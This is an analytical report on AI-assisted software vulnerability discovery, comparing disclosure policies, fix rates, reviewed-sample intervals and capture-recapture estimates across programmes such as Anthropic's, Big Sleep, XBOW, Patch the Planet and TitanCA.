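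Growth in the number of finders can't by itself make collisions common. Even if RAND's rate had grown 2.6-fold in 2026, as the number of finders credited in CVE records did, it would still be less than 4% in 90 days. For collisions to become routine, finders must also search the same programs more thoroughly or use tools that lead them to the same places.

### Five responses

Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline, but it now publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after filing a report. This gives companies that build the affected software into their own products time to prepare for a fix. If PHP's finders had done the same in August, website operators would have known to expect an important update by November. Attackers would also have known which program to examine, and that hint is more useful when an agent can search the whole program with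 little effort. Like Project Zero's notices, the leak of 20 October initially revealed no technical details, but it led the foundation to bring forward both its announcement and the release.

OpenAI's June 2025 policy for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software sets no fixed deadline by default. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which could take developers longer to fix properly. An open-ended period helps a team that faces a difficult choice between repairs, as PHP's did. But it also removes the pressure to choose and leaves more time for a collision. With ten other finders in the picture-viewer example, the chance of a collision rises from 40% in 90 days to 88% in a year.

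According to Lbath and colleagues, the Linux kernel developers ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public. This policy fits the argument that someone else can get the same result from the same model. It also lets more developers help with a fix, whereas private handling leaves all the work to a few security specialists.

The argument is weaker for a flaw that only a restricted model can find. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. If that delay also holds for real flaws, a 90-day private period could still protect users from attackers who rely on open-weight models, but not from those who have access to a similarly capable closed model or find the flaw without AI.

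curl chooses by severity. Since October 2026 it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public and kept more serious ones private. As curl rarely publishes a high-severity flaw, nearly all of its security work now happens in the open. The risk is that somebody has to judge the severity before the team has finished investigating. A flaw that looks minor may turn out to be serious after everyone has read about it, much as PHP's memory flaw seemed impractical to exploit in 2024.

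Some bounty programmes have changed what they accept rather than when they publish. Google's programme for open-source software and GitHub's own now require proof with each report. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the effect and rate the evidence for this approach as weak. Requiring proof should reduce invented reports, but it can also exclude real flaws, such as wolfSSL's CVE-2026-5446, which nobody had reproduced when Anthropic sealed its report. A leaked report also does more harm if it includes a proof. The PHP Foundation said that Calif's video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

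### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The main argument for secrecy is that users can't protect themselves until a fix exists, and many need time to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines and manual updates took 41. If a flaw is public from the first day, all users are exposed while developers are still writing the patch. Releasing PHP's fix as soon as the leak began would also have exposed users, because Linux distributions and other distributors had not finished packaging it.

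Secrecy helped people using old versions of PHP much less, because the project fixes only versions 8.2 and later. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported a version that no longer gets updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. For those systems, coordinated disclosure only postponed the danger, although some operators could use the warning to take a site offline, as companies and governments did with hundreds of websites on 21 October.

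Publishing a fix also gives attackers information, since the one line added to the picture viewer would reveal its flaw. In July 2026 WordPress released a patch for its publishing software, while the finders withheld the technical details. Public exploit code began to appear within hours, and there were reports of mass attacks two days later. Lbath and colleagues also cite a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time of each release. The PHP Foundation therefore objected to Chainguard's early packages, even though they contained no description of the flaws. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment on the accusation.

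A leak becomes more likely as more people know about an undisclosed flaw. In PHP's case, those people included several security companies and the distributors preparing the update. In China, manufacturers must report flaws to the state, so officials know too. Developers may also paste a secret report into a public chatbot to get help with their growing workload. As far as anyone has shown, PHP's private period failed because of leaks, not because an attacker rediscovered the flaws. But each new finder increases the number of people who know, so leaks are hard to separate from duplicate discoveries.

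Secrecy can also slow repairs. One solution PHP's team considered in 2024 needed the cooperation of many extension developers, which the foundation said "seemed impossible to coordinate". A public discussion would have reached those developers and might have settled the argument years earlier. It would also have let anyone try to turn the theoretical attack into a real one before the fix was ready. Nobody can know now whether a fix or a working attack would have come first, so it is unclear whether openness would have been safer.

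Data on repairs don't show that public reports get faster fixes. Lbath and colleagues give figures for two automated programmes that predate language-model agents. Google's syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel and posts its reports on public mailing lists, had 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days, compared with 71% for OSS-Fuzz, which reports privately at first. The comparison is rough because projects chose to join OSS-Fuzz and built it into their work, and because kernel crashes may be harder to fix or less important. Still, making a report public is evidently not enough to get a flaw fixed if nobody has time to write a patch.

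### How disclosure rules change the counts

The same flaw can appear in public statistics within days, after several months, or never, depending on who found it and which disclosure rule applies.

| Rule | What outsiders can count before a fix | What they can count later |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's deadline and early notice | Reports for each vendor and product | Fixed flaws, and unfixed ones whose deadline has passed |
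| OpenAI's open-ended period | Only the totals that OpenAI or its partners publish | Disclosed flaws, with no fixed date for disclosure |
| Linux's request | Public reports, including mistaken ones | Fixes and CVE records |
| curl's rule for low and medium severity | Reports, including undecided and rejected ones | Confirmed flaws and rejected reports |
| curl's rule for more serious flaws | Usually nothing | Confirmed flaws, when the fix comes out |
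| A bounty programme that requires proof | Usually nothing | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

curl's open process allowed VulnCheck to report an interim count of six confirmed OSS Scanner findings, which later became five. A private process would have shown outsiders only the final five, without the 40 that the team did not accept as vulnerabilities. Openness therefore makes it possible to calculate precision, but it also produces figures that can change within days.

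When flaws are handled privately, outsiders can't see duplicate reports until publication. An outsider would have counted no PHP2Shell flaws until 20 October, but by the next day there were two CVE records. If Calif, OpenAI and Wiz each listed both flaws in its findings, adding up the three lists would count them as six. Other totals may include similar overlaps that outsiders can't see. Patch the Planet had reported 2,118 findings by November, of which 506 (24%) had been fixed, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how many of those flaws other programmes had also reported.

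A second finder can't check whether a secret flaw has already been reported, so the maintainer receives another report. Anthropic's ledger of hashes doesn't help, because a finder can't search it for a flaw without the exact document behind the hash. If a project makes its reports public, later finders can check them first and avoid sending duplicates. The number of reports may then fall even if people find just as many flaws.

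Some flaws have neither a CVE record nor a GitHub advisory even after they are patched, so a count based on those identifiers would miss them. In May 2026, this was true of nine of the 97 patched flaws that Anthropic knew of from its programme.

Shortening a deadline can also cause a surge in publications, even if the rate of discovery stays the same. Suppose a programme reports 100 flaws every month and publishes each one when its deadline expires. In January it shortens the deadline for new reports from 90 days to 30, as Anthropic will for severe flaws in 2027. The flaws reported in November and January both become public in February, and those reported in December and February become public in March. Publications double to 200 in both months and then return to 100. Someone who saw only the publication dates might conclude that the programme had started finding flaws twice as fast.

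The Linux request could distort the share of flaws credited to AI, because that share depends on finders saying that they used a language model. Someone who wants a flaw kept private now has a reason not to mention the model, and the large majority of records already name no AI tool.

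## How finding counts can be compared

Disclosure rules affect when a flaw is counted, but even counts from the same day can measure different things. The table lists the main counts from each case. A dash marks information that nobody has published, such as a full list of the software searched.

| Case | Software searched | Count | Stage | Who confirmed it | Out of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
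| AI Cyber Challenge | Copies of open-source projects | 54 planted flaws | Found | Organisers | 63 planted flaws | August 2025 |
| Big Sleep | — (SQLite and others) | 82 reports | Fixed | Maintainers | 87 reports | October 2026 |
| XBOW | — (websites) | 130 reports | Fixed | Website owners | About 1,060 reports | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, firms' review | More than 1,000 projects by May | 6,009 findings | Judged real | Six outside firms | 6,376 reviewed | 2 November 2026 |
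| Anthropic, patches | As above | 629 findings | Fixed | Maintainers | 5,087 reported | 2 November 2026 |
| curl's batch from OSS Scanner | curl | 5 reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Maintainers | 45 reports | 18 November 2026 |
| wolfSSL | wolfSSL | — (about 97%) | "Confirmed" | wolfSSL | — | October 2026 |
| 360 | — (Windows, Office and others) | 212 flaws | "Authoritatively verified" | — | — | 2 September 2026 |
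| Mozilla | Firefox | 271 bugs | Fixed | Mozilla | — | 21 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Its own products | More than 1,400 flaws | Fixed | Microsoft | — | October 2026 |
| CVE list | Any software | 89,749 records | Published | Numbering authorities | — | January to October 2026 |
| PHP2Shell | PHP | 2 CVE records | Fixed | PHP's developers | — | 21 October 2026 |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. The closest pair is Big Sleep's 82 of 87 and Anthropic's 629 of 5,087, because outside maintainers made the fixes in both cases and the dates are days apart. The two rates can be compared as shares of reports that led to a fix, but they don't show which agent is better, because a Google expert had already discarded Big Sleep's weaker findings.

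The firms' verdicts on Anthropic's findings are roughly comparable with Doyensec's verdicts on XBOW and Aikido, and with the 41 real bugs among curl's 45 reports, because in each case people outside the company that built the system decided whether a defect existed. The five vulnerabilities that curl accepted are a narrower count, since a real bug is not always a vulnerability. They are better compared with the roughly 5% of reports that curl accepted in 2025, although its requirements have risen since.

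A count is often most comparable with an earlier count from the same source, as with the CVE list's totals for 2025 and 2026. Mozilla's count of 271 isn't comparable with Microsoft's 1,400, because Mozilla's covers one model's findings and Microsoft's covers flaws found by anyone with any tool. The contest's result of 54 out of 63 is comparable only with other tests on known flaws. 360's count of 212 isn't comparable with any other in the table, because neither the judge nor the number of findings submitted is public.

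Lbath and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each result. The lowest grade is for results that only the system's builder reports, the middle grade is for results with checkable details such as named targets, and the highest is for results that an independent party has confirmed. XBOW's 2025 result gets the lowest grade, and Anthropic's May 2026 result gets the highest.

Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* compares claimed totals with public CVE records, which can make accurate claims look inflated. For XBOW, it lists about 1,060 submitted reports and three CVE records. The reports date from 2025 or earlier, while the three records date from early 2026. The reports also concern companies' websites, whose flaws rarely get CVE records. For Firefox, Sonatype lists 271 claimed bugs and three credited records, but Mozilla had put the 271 bugs in other records that each cover multiple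 bugs.

Counts also depend on which records the search includes. In an early search for flaws found by Anthropic, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned the company, 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Project Glasswing. Different programmes' totals can also overlap. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, so both companies could count it.

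### Fix rates by programme

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to a fix, grouping programmes by how their reports reach the people who can repair the code. The figures for OSS-Fuzz, syzbot and Project Zero predate language-model agents. The OSS-Fuzz figures come from a 2021 study by Ding and Le Goues.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share | Period or date |
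|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days, 2021 study |
| Project Zero | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% | Reports from 2019 to 2021, counted February 2022 |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 |
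| Anthropic, after a firm's review | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | November 2026 |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |

The split of Anthropic's reports differs by nine from the one on its dashboard, but the total is the same.

Curated reports have fix rates of 58 to 94%, compared with 5 to 26% for bulk reports. Lbath and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to the way reports arrive, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

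The targets range from a single kernel to thousands of companies' websites. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot also report all kinds of bugs, not only vulnerabilities. The reports differ in age too. Some of Project Zero's had been open for up to three years, while more than half of Anthropic's had probably been out for less than 90 days. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures avoid this problem by allowing every report the same 90 days.

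Anthropic's two rows are the best comparison in the table because the finder and the date are the same. Reports that a firm had reviewed were five times as likely to lead to a fix as those sent directly. Age doesn't obviously explain this, because the direct reports weren't clearly newer. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings directly and 467 after review, which is up to 35% of November's direct reports and 25% of the reviewed ones. The removal of duplicates makes this comparison of ages uncertain.

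Severity could explain much more, since the firms review the most serious findings first. Suppose maintainers fix 45% of severe reports and 5% of mild ones, whoever sends them. If half of the reviewed reports are severe and all of the direct ones are mild, maintainers fix 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of the direct ones, even though the review had no effect. Comparing reports of equal severity would help separate the effect of review from that of severity.

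### Patch the Planet and the meaning of "bulk"

Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits started with OpenAI in June 2026, doesn't fit well into the division between curated and bulk reports. According to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one of its engineers spends a full week on each selected project. The engineer first asks the maintainers which parts have had little attention, then searches the code with OpenAI's models, checks the results, and writes and submits fixes.

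That is at least as much human work as Google describes for Big Sleep. Lbath and colleagues may have called the programme "bulk" because of the number of its reports. Counting it as curated would widen the curated range to 24–94%, which overlaps the bulk range.

The programme's page breaks down an earlier, slightly lower total. Of 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, 1,376 were waiting for a patch, 207 had a patch that the project had not yet accepted, and 472 had an accepted patch. Unlike the totals on Anthropic's dashboard, these three groups don't overlap, and they add up to the number of reports.

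Maintainers had accepted 472 of the 679 patches written, or 70%. The overall rate is low mostly because nobody had written a patch for two-thirds of the issues. The 70% may overstate the typical acceptance rate if the engineers began with the easiest or most important repairs, but it suggests that an issue is much more likely to be fixed when a patch is ready.

The count for the programme's first week also depends heavily on what is counted. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 public issues across 19 projects. In a list of that week's public work, Trail of Bits (2026) counts 37 of the pull requests as accepted. Adding the 64 pull requests to the 51 issues would be wrong, because an issue and a pull request can concern the same bug.

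### Following reports by month of submission

A growing programme can have a low fix rate even when maintainers work quickly, because most of its reports are new. In a hypothetical programme, the number of reports doubles every month. Maintainers fix 10% of each month's reports by the end of that month, 30% by the end of the next, 50% a month later and 60% a month after that.

| Month sent | Reports | Fixed by the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
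|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| February | 200 | 10% | 30% | 50% | |
| March | 400 | 10% | 30% | | |
| April | 800 | 10% | | | |

By the end of April, maintainers have fixed 60 of January's reports, 100 of February's, 120 of March's and 80 of April's. That is 360 of 1,500, or 24%, the same rate as Patch the Planet's. If the programme had sent the same number of reports each month and maintainers had worked at the same speed, the rate would be 37.5%.

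Each column of the table compares reports of the same age. A drop in the first column from 10% in March to 5% in April would be a sign that maintainers were falling behind. The same drop in the overall rate would be hard to distinguish from the effect of new reports.

Anthropic's published totals allow only a rough version of this analysis. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 findings to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, when those reports were at least 164 days old, the total number of patches had reached 629, including any for later reports. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 6% and 39% of the early reports, depending on how many of the new patches were for them. The upper limit would be higher if some of the 1,596 were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.

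The date filter on Anthropic's dashboard uses the date of discovery, and a finding can wait months for review before the maintainer hears of it, so the filter doesn't solve the problem.

### An uncertainty interval for a reviewed sample

A programme with too many candidates to review can estimate how many are real by checking a random sample. Suppose reviewers draw 200 of 10,000 candidates by lottery and judge 160 real, or 80%. Another draw would give a slightly different share. The usual 95% interval is the share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number reviewed):

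1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The interval therefore runs from 74.5% to 85.5%, or 7,450 to 8,550 real candidates. If reviewers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. If they reviewed only 50 candidates, the interval would be twice as wide.

The calculation fails if reviewers choose the candidates that look most promising. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 look severe and 90% of those are real, while only half of the other 8,000 are. The true share is (1,800 + 4,000) / 10,000 = 58%. Reviewers who take 200 of the severe ones will find that about 180 are real and calculate an interval of 86 to 94%. Reviewing a larger number of the severe ones would narrow the interval around 90%, still far from the true 58%.

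Anthropic's figure of 6,009 out of 6,376 reviewed candidates would give a narrow interval of 93.7 to 94.8%. That interval applies to the whole list of candidates only if the firms' selection for review was effectively random, but they gave priority to severe findings. Without an assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 16 to 99%.

A random sample could narrow that range a great deal. At their average pace since May, the firms could review 200 randomly chosen candidates from the backlog in just over a week. If 160 were real, the estimated share of real ones among all 37,966 candidates would be about 78 to 87%. But the firms would spend part of that week on minor findings, which would delay reports of serious ones, so Anthropic has a reason not to do this often.

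The simple formula is unreliable for small samples with very high or low shares. For XBOW's 31 real findings out of 32, it gives an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's method avoids this and gives a range of 84 to 99%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the findings came from only two applications, and findings in the same application tend to resemble each other.

### Estimating flaws that nobody has found

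Neither of these methods estimates how many flaws a search missed. Capture-recapture can, if two systems search the same software. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate numbers of migrating fish, and Lincoln, who used it in 1930 for waterfowl. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* credits the security specialist Dan Geer with applying it to software flaws about a decade ago, and illustrates it with frogs in a pond. Somebody catches 41 frogs, marks and releases them, and later catches 62, of which 6 have marks. The estimated population is 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

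Suppose system A finds 100 flaws in a program, system B finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 100 flaws, so it seems to find about 20% of whatever is there. Its 80 findings should then be 20% of the total:

100 × 80 / 20 = 400 flaws

Systems A and B together found 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 different flaws and missed about 240 of the estimated 400. The estimated recall is 25% for A and 20% for B.

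The estimate is less precise than it looks. Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives (101 × 81) / 21 − 1 ≈ 389, with a 95% interval of about 264 to 513. The interval uses the variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a paper that uses the method to count betting markets.

That interval also assumes that the searches are independent, as *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) explains. A flaw that A finds must be no easier for B than any other flaw. This is unlikely, because some flaws are easier for almost every system. Suppose the program really has 250 easy flaws and 500 hard ones:

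| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| A finds | 32% = 80 | 4% = 20 | 100 |
| B finds | 24% = 60 | 4% = 20 | 80 |
| Both find, on average | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

The formula still gives 400, although the program has 750 flaws. It would also give 400 if the program had another 1,000 flaws that neither system could find. When both systems tend to find the same easy flaws, the estimate is therefore better treated as a lower limit.

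Language models' success varies greatly by type of flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found every case of SQL injection (tampering with database commands) but no cases of cross-site request forgery, the type of flaw that Otto found in a WordPress plugin. Both results cover only flaws that Snyk's own static analyser had reported. A related study of repairs, *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), tested 14 models on 56 flaws. Only two flaws were patched by exactly one model, and the models tended to patch the same manageable ones. Systems that search for flaws may also tend to find the same ones, but the study didn't test that.

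The estimate can also be too high. An agent and a static analyser may be good at finding different vulnerabilities, so they share fewer findings than chance would predict. False findings also raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes for lists of citations. If 20 of B's 80 findings are false, the correct calculation is 100 × 60 / 20 = 300, not 400. Both lists therefore need checking before comparison.

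In Doyensec's test of two AI agents, Aikido had 49 real findings and XBOW had 31, and the testers matched seven findings between the two. The agents found 73 different flaws in total. From the overlap, Chapman's formula estimates that the two applications contained 199, with an interval of 95 to 303. But Doyensec suspected that closer review would find more matches, and with 14 matches the estimate would fall to 106. The estimate is too uncertain to calculate either agent's recall rate, but it suggests that the agents missed many flaws.

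Using more than two systems helps because the counts of flaws found by only one system, by two, and so on help show how much the flaws differ in difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes several models for estimating the total number of bugs in software testing. In one of its examples, six rounds of testing had found 12 bugs, and the model predicted 24 in total. None of these models can reveal a type of flaw that every system misses.

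### What TitanCA's search effort adds

Most programmes publish what they found but little about how much they searched. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that its system, a project of Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, had analysed code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories by March 2026. Developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the flaws it found. Of these, 118 had CVE records, so a search of the CVE list would have missed 42% of the confirmed flaws.

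TitanCA examines code changes as developers submit them. It compares each function with a collection of known vulnerable code and uses a language model to check whether any resemblance matters. If this step finds nothing, a lightweight model screens the function. Four agents then hold a mock trial for any code that still looks suspicious. One argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the debate and the last gives a verdict.

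TitanCA's stated effort works out to one confirmed flaw per 626 repositories. By May 2026, Anthropic's programme had about one patched flaw for every ten projects searched, a yield about 60 times as high. That ratio doesn't measure how much better Anthropic's search is, because Anthropic sends agents through whole projects that many people depend on, while TitanCA may have examined only a few changed functions in some repositories. The number of functions or lines examined would be a fairer measure of effort.

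The article also gives no cost for TitanCA. Zhang and colleagues write that running the cheap screening before the mock trial reduced the cost per function "substantially", but give no figure. Anyone choosing between TitanCA and an agent that costs $20,000 per search would need to know what TitanCA costs.

The number of rejected reports is missing too. The count of 203 includes only flaws that developers confirmed and fixed. If TitanCA had sent 250 reports, its fix rate would be 81%, similar to the rates of the curated programmes. If it had sent 2,030, the rate would be 10%, among the lowest of the bulk programmes.

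Even a good filter produces many false alarms when flaws are rare. In tests, TitanCA's screening model caught over 77% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones. At these rates, if ten of 10,000 functions were vulnerable, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 1,998 safe ones. The mock trial then removes some of the false alarms, but the article doesn't give the number that remain.

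### What a published count should state

Lbath and colleagues advise finders to publish the number of targets and reports behind each result, and want CVE records to name the tool that found the flaw. They describe this advice as a deduction that has not been tested against the records. They think a result can stand alone if it states its denominator and covers hundreds of findings, but that a small sample needs support from other evidence.

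Together with the gaps in the cases above, this suggests that a published count should state:

- the date, the unit and the stage reached, with duplicates listed separately
- who confirmed the findings, and whether "confirmed" includes bugs that the maintainer won't treat as vulnerabilities
- how much software the system searched, and at what cost
- how many findings people reviewed, and how they chose them
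- how many reports went out each month, and how many of those maintainers fixed or rejected
- which AI system took part, and what people did

Fix rates are best calculated from the findings reported to maintainers, who are unlikely to patch flaws they haven't heard about. In May 2026, eWeek published an article titled *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The headline names the AI system and correctly calls the findings candidates. The article mentions 97 patches, which is 6% of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had reported but only 0.4% of all 23,019 candidates.

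A more informative headline would be "Maintainers have fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws reported by Anthropic", with a note that Anthropic sent most of the reports without an outside firm's review. The totals can't show whether patching lagged, because they don't include the dates when Anthropic sent the reports.
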